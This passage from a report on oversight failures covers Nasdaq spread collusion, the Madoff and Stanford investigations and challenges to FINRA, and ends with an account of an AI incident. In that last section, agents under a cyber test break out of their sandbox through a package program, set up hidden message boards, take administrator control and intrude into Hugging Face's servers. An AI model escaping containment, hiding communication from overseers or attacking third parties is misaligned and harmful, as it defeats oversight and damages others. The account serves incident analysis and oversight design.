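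Christie and Schultz found that neither trading activity nor the other influences on spreads they tested could account for the gap. They told reporters that they had no conclusive proof of collusion but knew of no other plausible explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994), the NASD's chief operating officer, Richard Ketchum, called the study "irresponsible" and "slanderous". He did not dispute that spreads in these stocks almost never fell below 25 cents.

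An argument by elimination depends on considering every plausible alternative, and other economists soon proposed more. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributes the pattern to preference trading, the practice of sending orders to a favoured dealer whether or not that dealer has the best quote. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995) accepted that Nasdaq's spreads were substantially wider than those of comparable New York stocks and that ordinary economic factors could not explain the difference. Its signatories still found no convincing public evidence of effective collusion. They doubted that as many as 60 dealers in a stock could maintain a cartel when any qualified firm could start dealing in that stock by notifying Nasdaq.

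On 24 May 1994, senior NASD officers met about a hundred traders at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns, showed them slides of the spreads in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco, and urged them to narrow those spreads. Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on 26 May, and the next day dealers in the three stocks began using odd eighths much more. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reported that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly 50%. The timing suggests that dealers dropped a scheme once it became public, which would support Christie and Schultz, but timing alone can't separate the effect of the newspaper reports from that of the meeting.

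Economists were still arguing more than a decade later. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that had left Nasdaq for the New York or American exchange and found that spreads fell much more for those whose dealers had avoided odd eighths. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the study with 1,044 moves and traced the whole difference to a few thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads. Both had ties to interested parties. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the market makers, and the NASD had engaged Benston in 1995 to review Christie and Schultz's work, although he says his later paper had no support from outside the universities. A leading finance journal rejected that paper, and his draft includes the referee's report and his reply.

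### What the NASD knew

Members of the NASD's own Trading Committee described the convention at a meeting on 27 June 1990, so the NASD did not have to infer it from prices. The committee was discussing a letter from the New York Stock Exchange, which had written to a Nasdaq company in August 1989, arguing that Nasdaq's spreads were wider than its own and inviting the company to move. Seven of the nine members present worked for market makers. One called the custom an "ethic" of the Nasdaq market, and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread would get calls asking why. Senior NASD staff attended, including people from the legal and market surveillance departments.

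The committee decided that the "ethic" was an "internal" matter for a traders' association in New York, and the NASD took no further action. The SEC observed that this left the problem with the people with the least incentive to solve it.

Two years later, a senior NASD executive whose job was to find ways of reducing spreads wrote a memorandum, dated 30 June 1992, that went to most of the organisation's senior officers. The SEC quotes it at length in the appendix to its report. The executive calculated that the average inside spread had grown 63%, from 22.6 cents in early 1989 to 36.9 cents in May 1992. He pointed out that Apple always moved in quarters while MCI, a telephone company, moved in eighths, and asked what the difference was. He also described peer pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. He admitted that he had only anecdotes, but wrote that "enough people have said it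 for me to believe it to be true". He wanted the NASD to protect dealers who competed on price and to make clear that coercing them broke its rules.

At a meeting in July, senior managers asked for specific instances of harassment. The executive had none, and the NASD did not look for any. NASD witnesses later told the SEC that they had not pursued the matter because they lacked specific information. The SEC rejected this explanation because the purpose of an investigation is to find such information. An AI developer could use the NASD's reasoning to ignore staff who had heard that a model was misbehaving but had no transcript.

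The NASD could have started an inquiry in 1992 without much difficulty. Nasdaq's own data recorded each dealer's quotes and the time of every change. Christie and Schultz lacked individual dealers' spreads, so they could see that odd eighths were missing but not the 75-cent dividing line in spreads that determined where they were missing. The NASD could have repeated their test on better data and then had its enforcement staff question traders.

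The NASD treated wide spreads as a commercial problem. It worried about losing companies to the New York Stock Exchange, and tried to narrow spreads by changing the trading system and its rules. One rule required each dealer's spread to be no more than 125% of the average of the three narrowest in that stock. If a few dealers narrowed their spreads, the others would have to follow, so the rule gave dealers another reason to pressure anyone who tried to narrow theirs. The NASD's surveillance department warned in its business plan for 1993 and 1994 that the policy "may lead to collusion amongst firms to widen spreads".

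By late 1993 the NASD also had a draft of Christie and Schultz's study. When the press reported the findings in May 1994, the NASD mounted a public relations campaign and commissioned economists to rebut them. In an internal memorandum, it called these economists "our surrogates". Under an earlier contract for a separate study of trading costs, the NASD could stop publication by paying the economist an extra $1,000. It had kept this right because "poor results" might bring bad publicity. Outside research is worth very little to readers who do not know it was done on such terms.

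A senior officer who had read the 1992 memorandum assured market makers that neither the NASD nor the SEC had "ever found anti-competitive practices to exist in our market". This denial was literally true, but the NASD had found none because it had not investigated.

### Market makers and the disciplinary process

Member firms had a guaranteed majority on the NASD's board until 1996, and market makers dominated several of the committees beneath it. Before the staff could bring a disciplinary case against a market maker or any other member, a district committee of fellow members had to approve it. The same committee then heard and judged the case.

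The NASD's enforcement priorities reflected this influence. Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, SOES, obliged market makers to trade at their displayed prices. Some small firms used it heavily, trading before market makers had updated their quotes, and the market makers hated them for it. The NASD set up a telephone line for reports of SOES violations, ran special sweeps of the firms involved and gave extra scrutiny to applicants likely to trade this way. When the staff brought one disciplinary case in 1992, a senior executive congratulated them on the "service quality" they had provided to "our market maker customers" and the individual investor. The SEC said that some of these small firms may well have broken the rules, but objected that the NASD's enforcement was unbalanced.

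The NASD was more lenient with market makers who broke the rules. They were supposed to honour the prices they displayed, but the NASD acted on a breach only after a written complaint, and the process could take months. In 1994 the SOES firms filed several thousand such complaints, and an NASD committee dismissed most of them on grounds that conflicted with the rule. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought six formal cases of this kind against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the biggest in the industry. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning of the SEC's concern.

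In June 1994 a small firm called Domestic Securities provided the specific instance of harassment that the managers had asked for in 1992. It complained that when it narrowed the spread in Intel from a quarter to an eighth, a market maker immediately sent it a one-word message, "Pathetic". The NASD wrote to the market maker, who replied that the message was about Domestic's refusal to trade. The NASD closed the case without checking its own audit trail, which would have shown that Domestic had in fact bought 1,000 Intel shares from that market maker.

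The NASD reopened the matter only in the autumn, after the Los Angeles Times had described this and two similar incidents. Investigators spoke to the three market makers, who all denied retaliating, and looked into no other incidents. A committee eventually sent one of the market makers a letter of warning, the NASD's lightest sanction.

### What the SEC's powers added

The SEC opened a formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994 that lasted more than 18 months. Its staff subpoenaed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines. They read hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, took testimony from dozens of traders, officials and committee members, and examined more than twenty market makers. They also obtained over a year of quote and trading data for all of Nasdaq.

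Market makers also traded on Instinet, a private, anonymous system closed to ordinary investors. There they used odd and even eighths about equally for the same stocks that they quoted only in even eighths on Nasdaq. This ruled out the most innocent explanation for the Nasdaq pattern, that traders find round numbers convenient. About 85% of their quotes on Instinet were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Nobody had a reason to object to a narrower quote on Instinet, because it did not oblige anyone to give the public a better price.

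The recordings and testimony showed how the traders themselves saw the convention. When spreads began to narrow in 1994, one head trader said on tape that "we might as well milk it for as long as we can". A trader with 35 years' experience, who had served on the NASD's Trading Committee, testified that economically there was "no earthly good reason" for the convention. Other recordings revealed practices that could not have been detected from the published quotes. In one, a dealer asked another to lower its bid from $18.25 to $18.00 before the market opened, then bought 8,000 shares at the lower price, which cost the seller $2,000.

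Christie and Schultz could show from public quotes that the pricing pattern needed explaining. The NASD had the same quotes with the dealers' identities attached, an audit trail of trades, and first-hand accounts from its own committee, which was more than enough to justify an inquiry. The SEC had all of that plus private recordings, which it obtained only because it could compel firms to hand them over. Christie and Schultz got as far as they did because Nasdaq published its prices. Most AI incidents have no comparable public record, and the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over was a rare exception.

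The NASD commissioned an outside review of itself, led by former senator Warren Rudman. It announced the plan on the same day that the SEC announced its own inquiry, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Launches Probe of Nasdaq Trading Activity* reported, and its chief executive promised an "independent review" of how Nasdaq was run and regulated. In September 1995, Rudman's committee reported that the NASD had not clearly separated regulating dealers from running a market, and that its structure suited the much smaller market of an earlier era. The committee recommended splitting the two functions between subsidiaries and giving the public at least half the seats on their boards.

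These were good recommendations, and the SEC later built on them. However, the Rudman Committee's mandate expressly excluded the matters the SEC was investigating. There was a reasonable case for not duplicating a federal inquiry, but the exclusion meant that the committee, though independent, could not tell investors whether dealers had fixed their spreads or whether the NASD had ignored the practice.

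### The settlement of 1996

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD committed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance, examination and enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* described this spending as a substitute for a fine and reported that an SEC-approved outside consultant would check compliance for three years.

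The NASD had already begun to reorganise along the lines Rudman had proposed. A new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, took over policing, and another ran the Nasdaq market. People from outside the industry now held a majority on the parent's board and half the seats on each subsidiary's. Under the settlement, the members' committees lost their power to block disciplinary cases, and professional hearing officers would preside over hearings, although industry representatives would still make up most of each panel. A larger internal audit staff would report to the board and could start its own inquiries into anticompetitive conduct.

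The NASD also had to build an audit trail that followed each order from arrival to execution, so that investigators could reconstruct what had happened to a customer's order without relying on the dealer's account. It agreed to ban dealers from coordinating quotes or retaliating against competitors, and to repeal or fix the 125% rule.

Besides better policing, the SEC relied on new rules that took effect in stages from January 1997. Dealers had to show the public the better prices they had been offering on private systems, and to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes. Even so, Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) saw signs that anticompetitive quoting had continued. They predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, because rivals could not punish them, and their data fitted the prediction.

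The Justice Department had settled civil antitrust charges with 24 large dealers in July 1996, but it found no evidence that all the market makers had met in a "smoke-filled room" and expressly agreed on the convention. The SEC said its own evidence was consistent with that. It argued that a convention that dealers enforced by harassment hurt investors whether or not anyone had formally agreed to it. The SEC made no findings against individual firms and noted that their involvement varied.

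Benston also objects that neither agency reported how common the damning telephone calls were. He is right that excerpts from thousands of hours of tape can't show this, and outsiders couldn't count the calls themselves. The quote data partly address his objection because they cover the whole market. They show how widely dealers followed the convention, but not how many did so out of fear and how many out of habit. The NASD and lawyers for the big firms also tried to tone down the findings, mostly without success, according to the Los Angeles Times.

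The SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. In December 1992, the American Stock Exchange had warned it in a letter that Nasdaq dealers kept their spreads wide for fear that other dealers would stop cooperating with them. The SEC's formal inquiry began almost two years later, after the academic study, the first lawsuits and several critical press reports. Although the SEC had strong powers to step in where the NASD failed, it still depended on outsiders to prompt it to act.

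### Whether the remedies lasted

Nine years later the SEC (2005) published a second critical report, about a trading firm called MarketXT. Nasdaq earned fees for reporting trades in securities listed on other exchanges, and it paid part of those fees as rebates to firms that reported enough of these trades. In March 2002 someone associated with MarketXT ran a program that rapidly bought and sold the same fund shares in offsetting trades, only to qualify for the rebates. He had asked a Nasdaq employee how many more trades he needed, and the employee confirmed that 18,000 would be enough.

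A few days later, a Nasdaq analyst checking an unrelated error noticed that the same broker was on both sides of MarketXT's trades. MarketXT blamed the pattern on unconnected day traders. A Nasdaq supervisor found this implausible and suspected that the rebates were the real motive. But nobody told NASD Regulation, whose own software had missed the trades. Nasdaq staff also didn't tell it that MarketXT and its affiliates were behind on their bills, at one point by more than $2 million. A senior Nasdaq official had intervened to keep the firm connected because it was bringing in business.

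This was a smaller failure than the one in the early 1990s, and the SEC called the failure to report the trades "limited". Other Nasdaq employees had referred three separate problems with MarketXT to NASD Regulation in 2002. The staff who did not report the trades had no formal training in their regulatory duties, and may have believed that an investigation was already under way. The SEC thought Nasdaq's wish for a larger market share might have affected their judgement, but did not find that it had. NASD Regulation also made a mistake. Its systems had flagged MarketXT's finances, and its staff collected the firm's documents but did not finish the review.

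The new structure had survived, but it could keep regulators from learning about misconduct. In 1990 the NASD's regulatory staff heard about the pricing convention and did nothing. In 2002 the regulatory staff were in a separate company, and the people who saw the suspicious trades worked for the business that profited from them. Rudman's committee had warned in 1995 that effective regulation required intimate knowledge of the market, which a regulator could not acquire or maintain "in isolation". An AI developer that moves its investigators into an independent unit would run the same risk if its engineers had no duty to tell that unit what they noticed.

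Most of the 2005 remedies dealt with this flow of information. Nasdaq trained all its staff in their regulatory duties, required them to report possible violations and set up a procedure for tracking each referral. It also began sending the NASD a monthly list of firms that had not paid their bills.

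## FINRA's review of itself after the Madoff and Stanford frauds

In 2007, the NASD merged with the part of the NYSE's regulatory arm that supervised member firms to form FINRA, which polices brokers. Within two years, FINRA had to explain why its examiners had missed the Madoff and Stanford frauds, two of the largest in American history. Its board appointed some of its own members to investigate.

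### A private regulator under public supervision

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation. At the end of 2008, it had a staff of about 2,800 and supervised 4,895 firms and 664,975 of their representatives (FINRA, 2009). Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors on its board, so the firms have less control than the NASD's members once had. Their fees still provide most of FINRA's funding, and it receives no tax money. The SEC approves its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its punishments. Peirce (2015), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, argues that this arrangement is not self-regulation.

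FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, so it relies on its Rule 8210, which requires member firms and people associated with them to hand over records and testify under oath. A firm that refuses risks expulsion, which would end its business with the public. FINRA cannot use the rule to compel outsiders, such as a foreign bank.

### Who investigated, and what they could see

Bernard Madoff, a respected New York market maker, confessed in December 2008 that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Estimates at the time put investors' losses at $64 billion. In February 2009 the SEC accused Allen Stanford, a financier with a brokerage in Houston, of selling about $7.2 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit (CDs, normally a safe form of bank saving) through a bank he controlled in Antigua. A jury convicted Stanford in 2012.

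Madoff's and Stanford's brokerages both belonged to FINRA. FINRA told senators in its *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that it or the NASD had examined Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for 20 years.

In April 2009 FINRA's board set up a special review committee of four governors from outside the industry. Charles Bowsher, who had run Congress's audit office, chaired it. The other members were Ellyn Brown, a former state securities regulator, Harvey Goldschmid, a former SEC commissioner, and Joel Seligman, a legal scholar who had sat on the NASD's board. Three industry governors advised them, and a law firm conducted the interviews and read the files. None of the four worked for FINRA's management, but they sat on the board that oversaw it, so FINRA's *2009 Year in Review* accurately describes their work as "an internal review".

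The lawyers read examination files from 2003 to 2009 and held 60 interviews, all with people who still worked at FINRA. Because court cases were under way, they did not question former staff or seek information from the SEC or the two men's firms. The board did not ask the committee to comment on personnel. The committee invited FINRA's senior executives to comment before it finalized its recommendations.

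These limits mattered most in Dallas, where FINRA's office examined Stanford's brokerage. Bernerd Young ran that office until 2003, and about half its staff resigned shortly after he left. In 2006 he became the brokerage's managing director of compliance. The committee said it found no sign in its interviews and files that his presence had compromised later examinations, but it had not spoken to Young or any of the staff who had left FINRA.

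### Five warnings about Stanford

The committee was frank within those limits. It found that the NASD received credible warnings about the CDs from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. One was an anonymous letter from September 2003, apparently written by an insider, that described a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington had learned in training that CDs were generally not securities, so he decided that the NASD had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC. He noted this in the NASD's database, which did not hold a copy of the letter. Nobody in Dallas read the letter until May 2009, after newspapers had mentioned it.

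In 2005 a Dallas examiner independently became suspicious. The bank paid the brokerage 3% of each deposit every year, but in his experience a CD referral earned $50 at most. The bank also claimed high returns from investing mostly in developed markets, which he thought would have made it "smarter than Goldman Sachs".

That July the SEC's office in Fort Worth sent the Dallas office a five-page letter about a "possible fraudulent scheme". It included a simple test of the bank's claims. Global share indices had fallen about 25% in 2002, and the bank said it kept at least 40% of its money in shares. To earn the 12.4% it reported that year, the bonds and other debt it held would have had to return about 40%. Customers already held about $1.5 billion of the CDs.

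The examiner misread the letter as a sign that the SEC had taken over the CD case and stopped pursuing it. A colleague opened a new examination, but it stalled on whether the CDs were legally securities. She was not a lawyer and researched the question with a paralegal. Her report to headquarters left out the $1.5 billion. A lawyer there spoke with the general counsel's office by phone for about five minutes and did not mention that the bank was offshore, although the legal answer depended largely on how well Antigua protected depositors. The examination ended with a $10,000 fine for faulty advertising. Senior managers first saw the SEC's letter in December 2008.

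FINRA's office in Boca Raton, Florida, did much better with less information. In late 2007 Dallas asked it to examine Stanford's Miami branch and said there were "no red flags". The Boca Raton director had noticed Stanford's advertisements and told his team to look into the CDs whether or not they were securities. The team took more than a year, partly because the brokerage answered two formal requests without revealing what the bank owned. In January 2009 examiners arrived unannounced at six branches and learned that only Stanford and one colleague knew about the investments that supposedly made up most of the $7.2 billion. The SEC sued the following month. Dallas had the same legal powers in 2005, so a lack of power cannot explain why it gave up.

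### Madoff and the question of jurisdiction

The committee criticized FINRA less harshly over Madoff. It found no evidence that anyone had tipped FINRA off about him, and it described how carefully he had hidden the fraud, using separate bank accounts and a separate office floor that the examiners never saw. In 2006, after an SEC investigation, he registered as an investment adviser and declared 23 clients and about $17 billion under management, but he kept telling FINRA that he had no customers. FINRA ran the database that held his declaration, under a contract with the SEC, but most of its examiners had no access to it.

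FINRA's files did contain clues. Cohmad, a small brokerage that shared Madoff's offices, received more than 90% of its revenue from him, supposedly for handling trades. Such fees should have varied with the volume of trading, but the payment was exactly $581,150.17 in each of eight months in 2005. Examiners asked about the fees and accepted the explanation without requesting any documents.

In 2006 Madoff's own firm began to report income from commissions, which is odd for a firm without customers. Nobody had updated the settings of FINRA's software since the mid-1990s. It raised an alert only when a new type of income exceeded 25% of the total, and the commissions came to 23%. An examiner noticed them anyway and asked about them, but again accepted the answer without checking it. The committee told FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms".

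The committee also concluded that FINRA was "fundamentally hampered" because it had no authority to enforce the law on investment advisers, and recommended asking Congress for that authority. The complaint has some merit, since examiners had little reason to read filings under a law they could not enforce. But the conclusion is convenient for a regulator because it turns a failure into an argument for more power, and the committee's own legal analysis weakens it. FINRA could already demand information about securities trades anywhere in a legal entity registered as a broker-dealer, and Madoff ran his fraud inside one.

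The excuse is even weaker in the Stanford case. FINRA has a rule that requires "just and equitable principles of trade", and it had applied this rule to misconduct unrelated to securities, including an employee's misuse of a colleague's credit card. The Dallas director wrongly thought that the rule could not support a case by itself. The committee did acknowledge that FINRA had not used its full powers.

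The trade press was harsher. InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009) saw "gaping and significant problems" in the examinations. Mary Schapiro, whom the committee's report does not mention, had led FINRA until she became the SEC's chairman in January 2009. A second InvestmentNews editorial, *Is Schapiro the right person to reform the SEC?*, concluded that FINRA had apparently been as incompetent as the agency she was now supposed to repair.

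Her successor at FINRA was Richard Ketchum, who had denounced Christie and Schultz's study when he was at the NASD. In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, he acknowledged shortcomings in the examinations and promised to act on the lessons, and this time he did not attack the findings. FINRA had already opened an office for whistleblowers and was planning a unit to detect fraud.

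### The SEC's report on its own failure

The SEC had less excuse than FINRA, because people had warned it about Madoff for 16 years. Its inspector general, H. David Kotz, whose job was to investigate the agency from within, spent eight months finding out what had happened to the warnings. He told the Senate how he conducted the investigation in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009).

The SEC's chairman asked for the inquiry on 16 December 2008, and two days later Kotz ordered everyone at the agency to preserve their records. His team searched about 3.7 million emails and hired specialists who restored some of the messages missing from the backup tapes. They took testimony from or interviewed 122 people, including former employees. They obtained trading records directly from clearing organisations and FINRA, so they did not have to rely on the SEC's files for the facts about Madoff.

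Kotz found six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. One complainant wrote three times, and the 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC responded to such complaints with three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never verified Madoff's trades with an independent party. In 1992 they wanted records from the central securities depository but got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. One of the teams drafted a letter asking the NASD for trading data but never sent it because it thought the data would take too long to review. Outside experts later repeated parts of these examinations and concluded that independent data would probably have exposed the fictitious trades, in a review that the SEC (2009)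 published that September.

Neither inquiry was fully independent, since the SEC's leadership had appointed Kotz and FINRA's board had appointed its committee. But Kotz had a permanent office with its own investigators, and he could follow evidence anywhere in the agency. He looked into personal conflicts, including that of an SEC official who later married Madoff's niece, and found no evidence that the relationship had affected the examinations. He also recommended that the SEC's chairman consider action against individual employees for their performance, a subject outside the FINRA committee's brief.

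One episode shows the difference in access. The committee mentions in a footnote that the SEC asked FINRA for data on Madoff's options positions in May 2006, but it does not give FINRA's answer. Kotz describes what appears to be the same request and reports that Madoff had no options positions on the date in question, although he told clients that he traded options in large volumes. FINRA had the data but did not know what Madoff had told his clients. The SEC's staff knew both and let the matter drop. Someone who read only FINRA's report would not learn that the fraud had been this easy to expose.

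The two reports show that a government agency won't necessarily catch what a private body misses. The SEC had subpoena power, detailed complaints and no members to protect, and it still failed. Afterward, though, an official with full access to the agency's records could establish what had gone wrong and answer senators' questions in public. Like FINRA's committee, a developer that reviews an incident through its current staff and its own files can be honest about what it finds and still miss the most important evidence.

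### A model of lax enforcement

Economists had already asked whether an SRO would want to catch its members committing fraud. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) assumes that an SRO tries to make its members as well off as possible. In the model, the SRO first decides how often to investigate members for fraud and how to punish them. The members then compete for customers, who know the SRO's policy.

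The logic is easiest to follow with made-up figures. Suppose a broker can steal $20 from a customer's trade. If the SRO investigates, it always discovers the theft, recovers the money and takes away the broker's fee. An honest broker earns the fee, *f*. A thief earns *f* + 20 if nobody investigates and nothing if somebody does. If *p* is the probability of an investigation, honesty pays only when

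*f* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*f* + 20), which is the same as *f* ≥ 20(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The fee must be at least $20 to keep the broker honest when the SRO investigates half of all trades, but only $5 when it investigates 80%. A rival can't win business by charging less than this minimum, because customers can work out that it would steal. Lax enforcement therefore keeps fees high even though the brokers compete.

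Suppose also that each investigation costs $10 and that customers ultimately pay for it. A trade then costs them $25 on average if the SRO investigates half the time ($20 for the broker and $5 for investigations), but $13 if it investigates 80% of the time ($5 and $8). Customers would choose the 80% rate. Brokers earn $15 more per trade at the 50% rate, so an SRO that serves brokers chooses that rate, as long as customers keep trading. No broker in this example steals, but customers pay more than is needed to keep brokers honest. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control of enforcement gives a group of otherwise competitive firms substantial market power.

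Suppose there is also a government that cares about customers but finds investigations more expensive than the SRO does. It would step in and raise the rate to 80% if the SRO investigated fewer than 70% of trades, but at 70% or above it would not think the increase worth the cost. If the SRO stays at 50%, the government steps in and the fee falls to $5. If the SRO raises its own rate to 70%, the government stays out and brokers can still charge about $8.60. The SRO therefore investigates just enough to keep the government out. The threat of intervention is Douglas's shotgun behind the door, but it leaves enforcement below the level that customers would choose.

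This example assumes that an investigation always finds the fraud, which was not true in the Madoff case. Deterrence depends on the chance of an investigation multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. FINRA and the SEC visited Madoff often, but they had little chance of success while they relied on him for the evidence. A government that cannot recognise a fraud also cannot tell that an SRO is missing it, so its threat to step in is much weaker. The model would predict undemanding procedures like FINRA's under such a weak threat.

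However, the Madoff and Stanford cases are not good evidence that FINRA went easy on its members to please them. The SEC, which had no members to please, did worse. FINRA's Dallas and Boca Raton offices had the same incentives but behaved quite differently. Inexperienced staff, poor communication and a narrow view of the job explain more of what the two reports describe. Members' interests may have influenced FINRA's budgets and procedures, but the committee did not investigate that.

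Weak investigations can also do harm. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that an SRO's investigations can displace the penalties that a bad reputation would otherwise bring, and leave customers worse off. The SEC's examinations of Madoff had a similar effect. According to Kotz, Madoff mentioned them to hesitant investors, who were reassured that the SEC had found no fraud. Several private firms that made their own basic checks, with no power to compel answers, decided that investing with him was unwise.

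### Alpine Securities and the limits of private punishment

After the Madoff and Stanford frauds, critics complained that FINRA did too little with its powers. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, argued in court that a private body should not have such powers.

Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* traces the dispute to March 2022, when FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. FINRA later tried to expel the firm sooner through an expedited proceeding. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* says the federal appeals court in Washington blocked that attempt in November 2024, holding that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had run out.

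The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's ability to give its powers to private bodies without controlling how they use them. The SEC could already review an expulsion afterwards, but the brokerage might have closed by then. The judges implied that barring an individual might be different because a barred person can do other work during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* notes.

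This ruling was preliminary, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that the court declined to decide the larger constitutional questions. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA responded by changing its rules so that an expedited expulsion takes effect only after SEC review. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Trump administration opposed the request, but Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that it did not defend FINRA's structure and argued only that the case was at too early a stage to be a good one for settling the matter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) took this to mean that FINRA was probably safe for now, but that the government must meaningfully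 oversee at least some of its actions.

The case went back to the trial court, where Alpine lost on 23 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell found most of the claims by Alpine and an affiliated firm inadequately argued. She said their remaining claim, that they had a right to a jury trial before FINRA could penalise them, belonged in an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal.

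Another appeals court took up the jury question that June in *Smith v. SEC*. The founder and main owner of a brokerage argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. He lost, but InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the judges raised doubts about FINRA and the SEC trying cases without juries.

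None of these rulings stopped FINRA from investigating firms or demanding their records. The appeals court in Washington objected to a punishment that could destroy a business before any public official had reviewed the decision. A private body that only investigated AI incidents and published its findings would probably face fewer constitutional objections than one that could shut a developer down. But it would have more trouble getting records, since brokers comply with FINRA's requests largely because it can expel them.

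## OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's own agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and their transcripts were on OpenAI's servers, so the company could investigate without asking anyone else for records. Hugging Face had its own logs, which let outsiders compare parts of OpenAI's account with evidence that OpenAI did not control. Few AI incidents leave a second set of records held by another organization.

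The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had given them no direct internet access. The agents exploited flaws in a program that supplied them with software packages, reached the internet through it, and used leaked credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did the rest.

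### Three early signals

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in, according to the company's technical report, published on 26 August. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents that had turned the package program into a message board while taking the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

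Late on 4 July the agents used the program so heavily that it went out of service. The next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the program offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also cleared the message board. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC the agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

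OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, yet its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Much the same thing happened at FINRA with several of the warnings about Allen Stanford. The people who had them did not pass them to anyone who could see what they meant.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had already informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack.

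OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. A day later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded only then that its agents were probably the attackers, and it announced this on 21 July.

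### What the public learned, and when

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement gave no indication that the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, or that Hugging Face had supplied the evidence connecting the alert to the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* soon reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The dates in OpenAI's August report support their account.

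The July statement also left out all three early signals. OpenAI may not have connected them with the attack by then, since it had known of its agents' part in the attack for only a day. An update of 28 July is harder to excuse. In it, OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". This was accurate, but only because it was confined to Hugging Face. A month later OpenAI revealed that a different internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI stresses that the two models had different later training and that it never intended to release the one involved.

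OpenAI staff disclosed more on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists the events they described, starting in May with an agent that had received a task it could not complete. The timeline includes the July outage but not the May sighting or the 27 June alert, both of which seem to have become public only with the technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the missed signals as news that day.

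OpenAI also published a shorter summary on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which differs slightly from the technical report on blame. In the technical report, OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas in the summary it accepts fault by saying that they "should have".

Five weeks is not long for an investigation of this size. Kotz needed eight months to establish how the SEC had missed Madoff's fraud. But OpenAI's earlier statements sounded more complete than they were, so anyone who stopped reading in July would have thought that OpenAI had caught the problem promptly and by itself.

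### Admissions and reassurances

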